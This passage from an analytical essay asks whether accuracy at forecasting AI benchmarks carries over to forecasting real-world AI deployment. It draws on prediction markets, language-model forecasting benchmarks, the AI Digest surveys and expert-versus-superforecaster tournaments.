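The researchers also found that the crowds gave probabilities that were systematically too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low in elections (Blizovsky, 2026, *Study from Tel Aviv University*, in Hebrew). Technology is the subject closest to AI, so a platform's good overall record may not apply to AI questions.

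Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and produce good overall calibration. Suppose a platform gives a 30% chance to each of 1,000 technology events and 1,000 election events. If 250 of the technology events and 350 of the election events happen, the platform looks perfectly calibrated because 30% of all the events happened, even though its forecasts were five percentage points too high for technology and five too low for elections. A benchmark forecaster who is well calibrated overall could likewise be overestimating some kinds of event and underestimating others.

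The technology result combines trend questions, such as the best score on a benchmark, with deployment questions, such as the release date of a phone. If crowds expected products too early but forecast benchmarks accurately, the average for the whole subject would still be too high.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to judging markets by calibration because good calibration does not require much knowledge, as the example of the pope's election illustrated. This limits what the study can show about transfer, since crowds could be similarly calibrated in politics and technology but know more about one than the other.

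There are also fewer than a million independent events. On Kalshi, for example, a single day's high temperature in one city settles a series of contracts, one for each temperature range. More importantly, the study measures how accurate crowds are and does not rank individuals. One set of people may trade on elections and another on technology, so accurate prices in both subjects would not show that anyone is good at both.

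Biases may also differ between platforms. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, time remaining and trade size. In Kalshi's political markets, calibration depended strongly on trade size. On Polymarket, the same effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for many trades belonging to the same market. Anyone correcting a technology forecast for the bias in the *PNAS* study should first check that the bias exists on their platform.

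Prediction markets can be very accurate on a narrow subject. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, studied five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. In six of the cities, the market beat the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast. Across all seven, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than the forecast's by the end of the first hour of trading. But traders can read the public forecast before they bet and they learn the result every day, advantages that people forecasting a new product don't have.

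### Language models as a second test

Language models can also help test how accuracy varies between subjects, since they can answer far more questions than a person has time for. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 yes-or-no questions in nine subjects. The models had to forecast as if the date were 1 July 2026. They could search a news archive and the web, and a filter removed pages that contained information from after that date.

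The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. With both kinds of search, the models averaged Brier Index scores of 63.2 on health, 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.14, 0.25 and 0.26. On weather and culture, the models did slightly worse than if they had always answered 50%.

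The differences between subjects are uncertain because there were only 24 questions about health, 16 about culture and 13 about weather. Having eight models does little to reduce the effect of luck, since they all forecast the same events. The gap between health and weather is about 0.12, with a standard error of 0.07 if Brier scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, a plausible value. Health and weather are also close to the two extremes of the nine subjects, and some gap between extremes would appear by chance even if all nine were equally hard.

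Questions on the same subject can also differ widely in difficulty. Kalshi traders forecast the next day's temperature, while the models' weather questions typically asked, weeks or months ahead, whether a figure would exceed last year's value or the official normal. A threshold near the normal value makes the outcome close to a coin toss. Among benchmark questions, it is easy to forecast that next year's best score will be higher than this year's, but much harder to forecast whether it will exceed the score that most experts expect.

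For the same questions, the table shows how much the average Brier Index in each subject changed when the models could search both the archive and the web, compared with answering from memory.

| Subject | Questions | Share that resolved yes | Change from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 27 | 78% | +6.3 |
| Culture | 16 | 69% | +5.4 |
| Weather | 13 | 69% | +4.3 |
| Finance | 77 | 62% | +4.3 |
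| Health | 24 | 62% | +4.0 |
| Economy | 65 | 49% | +2.7 |
| Politics | 33 | 73% | +2.1 |
| Sports | 17 | 53% | +0.6 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | 60% | −0.7 |

Technology gained the most, 3.5 points with the news archive alone and 6.3 with web search as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that questions about technology, health and culture often concern whether an announced event, such as a model release, drug approval or film opening, will happen as planned. The best evidence for such questions is on the websites of companies and regulators. The larger gain with web search fits this explanation, but with so few technology questions the difference could be luck, and some of it could come from later information that the filter missed.

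Many of these are deployment questions, so the result is relevant to whether general skill is enough. Without search, the most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 55.0 across all subjects. With search it came fourth, after reading less than one page per question. Models' scores without search correlated only weakly (0.24) with how much they gained from search, while the number of pages they read correlated with that gain at 0.83. A person with a good benchmark record who does not research the particular product may be in a similar position, but the comparison is only suggestive because people differ from language models in many ways.

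Models that research a question can still miss a surprising outcome. They gave a 72 to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast, including the industry forecasts the models had found. They also expected a coin with Donald Trump's likeness to arrive late because they had read about the long production schedule of a gold coin. The US Mint released a different coin, worth one dollar, on a faster schedule that it had not announced.

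A forecaster could also do well on some of these subjects by knowing only how often the answer is yes. Always answering 78% on the technology questions would have scored about 58, similar to the leading models' average across all subjects. On weather and culture, always answering 69% would have scored about 54 and beaten the models' average. Nobody could have known the exact share of yes answers in advance, but a raw score of 58 on technology would still be weak evidence of knowledge about technology.

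### Language models against the best human forecasters

Language models have recently caught up with strong human forecasters on mixed sets of questions. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the site's ordinary users but were significantly less accurate than a group of expert forecasters. Superforecasters were also ahead on ForecastBench in October 2025, with an average Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated that models would draw level in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

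By mid-2026, the gap on Metaculus between professional forecasters and bots (programs that use language models to make forecasts) had mostly closed. The site runs a regular contest between them called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

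| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, human professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The bots' forecasts needed careful selection, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

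Wang and colleagues also compared eight models with a human crowd on 54 questions that had a matching market on Polymarket. Six of the models scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market price when they could search, but all eight did worse than the market without search. The market price already reflects what traders have read, and the models seem to need the same information to match it.

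Some techniques that improve bots should work on any subject. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a statistical correction that adjusts a bot's probabilities to match how often events happened. The correction requires no knowledge of the subject, and it improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, compared with a gap of 0.020 between superforecasters and GPT-4.5. However, a correction based on the average bias across all subjects could make technology forecasts worse if their bias runs in the opposite direction.

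Other improvements depend on finding the right information. In a survey of bot makers that the review covers, bots that used more search services tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). The correlation could also arise because the most committed makers both paid for more services and built better bots in other ways.

FutureEval mixes subjects, as the geopolitical contest did, so its overall scores do not show whether the same bots or people lead in each one. Many of its questions also resemble trend questions, such as those in *FutureEval spring results* on the average US petrol price in April 2026 and the rank of March 2026 among the warmest Marches on record. Both have long series of official data, which a newly launched product lacks.

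## The AI Digest surveys, which put both kinds of question to one group

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey about 2025 that is probably the most direct comparison so far, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world outcomes. The figures somewhat support this conclusion, but they come from very few questions.

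### Who answered and when

The survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It covered five benchmarks, OpenAI's four risk ratings and the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Respondents also forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

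The question about public concern is less clearly about deployment than the one about revenue, because people can worry about AI whether or not anyone adopts a particular product.

Of the 421 respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were among the most bullish people in the world about near-term progress. A panel of economists or hospital managers might have made quite different errors.

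Every question was optional, and some people stopped partway. The first question, on a benchmark called RE-Bench, had 380 answers, and the revenue question had 317. Only 111 people gave a valid 80% range for revenue, and 149 did for RE-Bench. The benchmark and revenue results therefore come from overlapping but not identical groups.

OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, so two-thirds knew about a large jump in benchmark scores that the others could only guess.

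### The medians and the outcomes

| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
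| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Public concern | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution by a human expert, and higher scores are possible. The second values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are the scores OpenAI reported for o3.

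The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the outcome, partly because it fell between two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was below 24%, a score that o3 reached before the year began. People who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high.

Some of the other benchmark results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores measure slightly different things. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the coverage figure may still be based on the lower score.

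Respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Based on the few dozen explanations they gave, Epoch AI guesses that some ignored past trends and reasoned only that the exercises were hard, while others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny. The second mistake was about how companies behave, which forecasters usually need to understand to answer deployment questions.

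The people who gave the highest forecasts of public concern expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. The wording of the poll question probably matters a great deal. Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any answers, and very few name technology. When a pollster asked Americans directly about AI in October 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast, as Bull reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

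For OpenAI's risk ratings, respondents gave probabilities, so the median forecasts have Brier scores:

| Would OpenAI raise its rating? | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
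| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Not resolved | – |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But this average depends heavily on how the question about chemical and biological risks is resolved. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the average would be 0.14, a respectable score.

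The error on chemical and biological risks was partly technical. OpenAI's high rating required a model either to help experts develop a new kind of threat or to give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that models would not meet the first condition, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they failed to anticipate that models would meet the second.

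### Whether the group was better at benchmarks

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the group's ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. For revenue and public concern, the average was 65%. This gap is the survey's best evidence that the group's accuracy did not fully carry over from trend questions to real-world ones.

Revenue accounts for most of the difference. Respondents' ranges for public concern contained the outcome slightly more often than their ranges for Cybench, at 73% against 70%. Two questions can show little. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven questions, only revenue with public concern and revenue with Cybench have an average coverage as low as 65%, so if two questions had been labelled "real-world" at random, the result would have looked at least this bad about one time in ten. Having more than a hundred ranges per question does not help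 much, since everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome.

Comparing the medians is harder, because the questions use different units and the ranking depends on how the errors are measured:

- In proportion to the forecast, the real-world questions did worst. Revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, and the forecast for public concern was 3.2 times too high. Cybench's final score was only 1.3 times the forecast. But a benchmark score usually cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified could never have been more than 14% too low.
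- In terms of odds, Cybench did worse than revenue. The group expected about 1.6 solved exercises for each unsolved one, and the outcome was about 4.6, which is 2.8 times as many. By the same measure, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified were off by factors of 1.8 and 1.7, not far from the error on revenue.
- Compared with a forecast of no change, only public concern did badly. Repeating the old value would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median missed by 1.4. On the other six questions, including revenue, the median was closer than the old value.

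The revenue forecast also started from an outdated figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which is still well below the actual $30.4 billion but cuts the proportional error roughly in half. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew to about 4.8 times the corrected starting value.

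The survey's baseline for Cybench was also out of date. It gave the best score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model, which the organisers did not know. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding that to 45% instead of 35% gives a forecast of 72% and halves the error. Old data therefore made the group look worse on both its revenue forecast and the benchmark where its error was largest, so it does not explain why the revenue ranges did worse.

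Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which would be lower. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while the other explanations were too vague to tell. Even respondents who missed the difference would have forecast annualised revenue if they multiplied the survey's starting figure by an expected growth rate.

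Early forecasters on Metaculus also expected too little revenue. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) posed the same question, and an early median from seven forecasters was $15.7 billion. Half of their combined probability lay between $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion, and the outcome was just above that range. Later, 13 forecasters had raised the estimate to $29.9 billion. The AI Digest respondents had to forecast a year ahead and could not revise their answers. A source that is still being updated is probably better for people who need a revenue forecast during the year.

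The two real-world errors ran in opposite directions, so they do not suggest a simple correction. Anyone who concluded from the poll that AI enthusiasts exaggerate its effects, and so lowered their revenue forecast, would have made that forecast worse. Respondents were roughly right about how much the models would improve but still misjudged how much customers would pay for them, which is a small piece of evidence about how useful trend knowledge is.

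Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world outcomes partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from. This explanation fits the revenue question, where respondents had only a few scattered figures from press reports. It fits the question about public concern less well, since Gallup had published monthly results.

### What is known about individuals

The survey should also offer some evidence on whether the same individuals ranked high on both kinds of question, because each person answered several. But nobody seems to have published a correlation between respondents' accuracy on the benchmarks and their accuracy on revenue or public concern. Binksmith and colleagues plotted correlations between the forecasts themselves, and most were positive. This means that people who gave a high forecast on one question tended to give high forecasts on others, but not that the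 same people were accurate.

An accuracy correlation would be hard to interpret for the same reason. The outcomes for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue were all well above the median forecast, so anyone who forecast high on everything would have done well on all three. Luck could also easily hide a real relationship, since detecting one took about 600 forecasters in the earlier illustrative calculation, almost twice as many as answered the revenue question.

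A few individual results are public. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped create the survey, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* how three of its members performed in 2025. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Compared with other respondents, they did particularly well on Cybench and public concern.

General optimism cannot explain that combination, because they had to forecast higher than most people on the first question and lower than most on the second. This is slight evidence that some people's advantage extends beyond benchmarks. But the three are colleagues who discuss AI together, so their results are not independent, and they did not have an advantage on every benchmark. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two on RE-Bench. In each case they expected faster progress than occurred.

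Kokotajlo's result also shows how much timing affects a ranking. He ranked 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. The leaderboard is therefore more useful for choosing a forecaster when it compares people who had seen the same news.

Respondents' views on the long-term future of AI did not predict how accurately they forecast benchmark results. Those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher scores are better. The gap is very small, since scores on the leaderboard range from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

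This is partly because the two groups disagreed less about benchmarks than one might expect. People with shorter timelines tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that broad automation is decades away. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who helped to run the survey, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Their timelines differ mainly because they disagree about how much benchmarks show about progress towards human-level AI. AI Futures Project notes that the group's accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that its median date of 2030 for human-level AI is also about right. That inference assumes that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting human-level AI, which is in doubt.

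Another survey could eventually help. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published a questionnaire with about 30 questions, described in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). About half are yes-or-no questions that ask for a probability. The rest ask for a numerical range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini wanted people to replace vague claims, such as that AI can never reason, with claims that events could prove wrong. He promised to email respondents an update on their forecasts each January from 2026 to 2030.

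No graded results from Carlini's survey seem to be public. If he publishes them, they would show how the same people did over several years, which the 2025 AI Digest survey could not. Comparing calibration across the two surveys would take some care because Carlini asked for ranges with a higher chance of containing the answer. A group whose ranges contained it 80% of the time would be well calibrated in AI Digest's survey but overconfident in his.

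### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the 2025 survey. She recorded her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and later reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and somewhat too high on public concern. She thought she did fine on OpenAI's risk ratings. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, and she gives the actual figure as $30.5 billion.

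Cotra could come third despite errors like these because most other respondents made them too. Her revenue forecast was slightly closer to the outcome than the median of $16 billion, so it probably did little to lower her rank. Someone who hired her because she was one of the best forecasters in the group would still have received a revenue forecast that was too low by nearly half.

Cotra now thinks the most likely cause of her error was the survey's outdated starting figure. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total 2025 revenue, which turned out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, so a misreading could not explain the error. Her errors also contradict the common belief that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate AI's practical value.

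In January 2026, Cotra forecast whether AI would be able to do ten tasks by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about a 20% chance. She reviewed the forecasts in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
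| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much better or longer game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a publishable paper from scratch | Ambiguous |

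Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. It was unclear whether AI had reached the mathematics paper milestone. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that they could write up the results well enough without help.

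Most of these questions are about what AI can do, so they are closer to trend questions than to deployment questions. The party and the wedding come closest to deployment, since the system has to deal with guests and suppliers. Progress was also least ahead of her forecasts on these two tasks, although two are too few to establish a pattern.

Cotra's uncertainty about the party shows how a question about AI trends can differ from one about a specific deployment. All the necessary components seemed to exist, but she found no clear case of an AI system organising a party by itself. She thought the systems might already be able to do it, but only with more preparation and expense than anyone would want to devote to a child's party. She also noted that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI, so the results may overstate how fast AI is improving at ordinary work.

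### The 2026 questions so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with answers due by 25 January. The new questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The final results depend on the position at the end of December, but several of the outcomes are already partly visible. Cotra's own forecasts for the year allow a provisional comparison:

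| Measure | Value when she forecast | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Probably 174 in late November |
| Longest software task at 50% success | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | Her forecast already looked too low to her in March |
| Combined annualised revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | At least $131 billion, without xAI |

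The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. It had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, and Cotra's forecast of 169 continued that trend. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the best models from both OpenAI and Anthropic a "model score" of 174. He is probably using this index, since the scale fits. If so, the index has risen by about 20 points and her forecast was too low. On Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market that copies the survey question, an undated set of odds put the most likely range at 170 to 175, with a 29% chance.

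The second measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The survey question is how quickly this length is doubling. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours implies a doubling about every five months. Manifold's traders gave a 78% chance to faster growth, with a doubling time below five months, in an undated snapshot of *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*.

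The survey's method makes this question harder than it looks. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the record task lengths over a year, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. Two years that start and end at the same values can therefore have different doubling times, depending on when the improvements came. The traders also worried that METR's tests would not contain enough long tasks to measure the best models. A forecaster who understood AI progress well could still lose points on either detail.

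Cotra has again underestimated revenue, but so far by less than in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in late August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), citing a company filing, puts Anthropic alone at about $81 billion by 31 October. OpenAI's figure in early October was $50 billion by its own accounting. Together these make about $131 billion, 19% above Cotra's median but well inside her range of $60 billion to $300 billion. In 2025 the outcome was 79% above her forecast.

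Part of the improvement may come from an up-to-date starting figure. Her forecast would have been higher still if she had applied the growth rate she wrote beside it. She described $110 billion as a roughly fivefold increase from $30.5 billion, but it is a 3.6-fold increase, and a fivefold one would be about $150 billion.

The final answer could also depend on accounting. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. Mills explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that OpenAI's $50 billion becomes about $70 billion by Anthropic's method. This would raise the combined total to about $151 billion. The $20 billion difference is larger than the total revenue the median respondent expected from all three companies at the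 end of 2025. A forecaster could predict every sale correctly and still be off by $20 billion if the organisers choose a different accounting method from the one the forecaster assumed.

The public opinion question uses a YouGov poll on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. At the time of the survey, Americans who thought the drawbacks were greater outnumbered those who thought the benefits were by 11 percentage points. The odds on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* were widely spread, with a 27% chance that drawbacks would lead by 10 to 20 points and a 25% chance of a smaller lead. Cotra used a different poll, in which optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 points, and expected little change. Because net sentiment started out negative in one poll and positive in the other, a forecaster needs to know which poll will decide the question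 before considering how opinion might move.

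## Experts and superforecasters compared on AI questions

Unlike AI Digest, the Forecasting Research Institute selected the participants for two projects comparing domain experts with superforecasters. In each project, both groups badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the more recent project, their forecasts have been more accurate on some measures of AI use, the reverse of the result in AI Digest's 2025 survey.

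### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer.

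The results on four AI questions surprised nearly everyone. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
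| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were still far off. If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the experts had an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Fast progress in language models drove all four results, so they probably count as fewer than four separate surprises.

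Both AI experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress shortly before, according to the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that actual scores on benchmarks such as MATH fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". This evidence overlaps with the XPT's, which also used MATH as a benchmark.

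### Climate technology in the same tournament

The XPT also included questions on two green technologies, and both groups overestimated progress on them. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, which is 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

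The experts were closer on AI, while the superforecasters were closer on climate technology. One explanation for both results is that the experts in each field expected faster progress in their own technology than the superforecasters did, which proved right for AI but wrong for carbon capture. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore reflect enthusiasm more than skill, just as general optimism would have raised a respondent's rank in AI Digest's 2025 survey.

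The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so the results cannot show whether someone who forecasts AI well also forecasts carbon capture well. The superforecasters are a better test because they were not chosen for expertise in a particular subject. As a group, they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated progress in green technology, so no single correction would have fixed both errors.

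Although neither climate question is about AI, carbon capture resembles an AI deployment in one way. Once the machines work, companies still have to pay for plants, build them and find customers. Both groups seem to have underestimated how long that takes.

### Why the overall scores were almost equal

Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. This difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

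The experts' lead on AI is hard to see in the total because it came from few questions. A Brier advantage of about 0.235 on four questions adds only 0.025 to an average over 38. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. And many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, where being better informed hardly changes the score. A 2% forecast scores 0.0004, and a 5% forecast scores 0.0025. Anyone choosing an AI forecaster in 2022 by overall accuracy on such a list would have had no reason to prefer the experts.

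The typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, which were to forecast no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events and partly to questions about quantities that change slowly. Participants' knowledge might have helped more if the questions had covered more sudden changes.

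### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute had hoped short-run accuracy would show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All correlations between accuracy and these estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

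This result leaves open whether forecasting skill carries over, because it compares people's accuracy with their opinions, and nobody yet knows which opinions are correct. If half of the best forecasters think a catastrophe has a 1% chance and the other half think it has a 20% chance, the correlation could be zero even though one half is much nearer the truth. The result does mean that short-run records could not settle the dispute.

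In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Both groups' forecasts changed little over four months of discussion, even though the best arguments were rewarded.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some more closely related to deployment, such as the share of US output from software and information services, and labour-force participation in rich countries. Researchers will then be able to check whether the participants who did best on the 2022 benchmark questions also did best on these. On another question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that human-level AI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

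### What the LEAP panel expected of AI systems

The institute's second project is LEAP, the monthly panel of 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. It also surveys the public. Its first three rounds, in 2025, covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, and later rounds have covered AI research, robotics, the economy and security. Panel members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

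Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions. Where they differed, the experts expected somewhat more progress. Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and few of these differences were statistically significant. The groups' similar medians suggest that professional background alone changes an AI forecast very little, although it could still affect how accurate individuals are. Individual experts disagreed a great deal. This disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

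In one comparison, Murphy and colleagues separated members of the public with good records in other forecasting studies from those with poor records. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other. Like the XPT result, this finding concerns what accurate forecasters believe, and only later outcomes can show whether they were right.

Benchmark results quickly overtook the panel's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026. The median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% in 2030, but it was 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most members expected.

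Scores on a coding benchmark passed the forecast even sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, members forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

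A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so these percentages are less precise than they sound. When the panel answered, each of the best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. A score of 33% is five problems, 53% is eight, and the median forecast of 14% is about two. A few lucky solutions could explain some of the error, but not a forecast that put today's score five years away.

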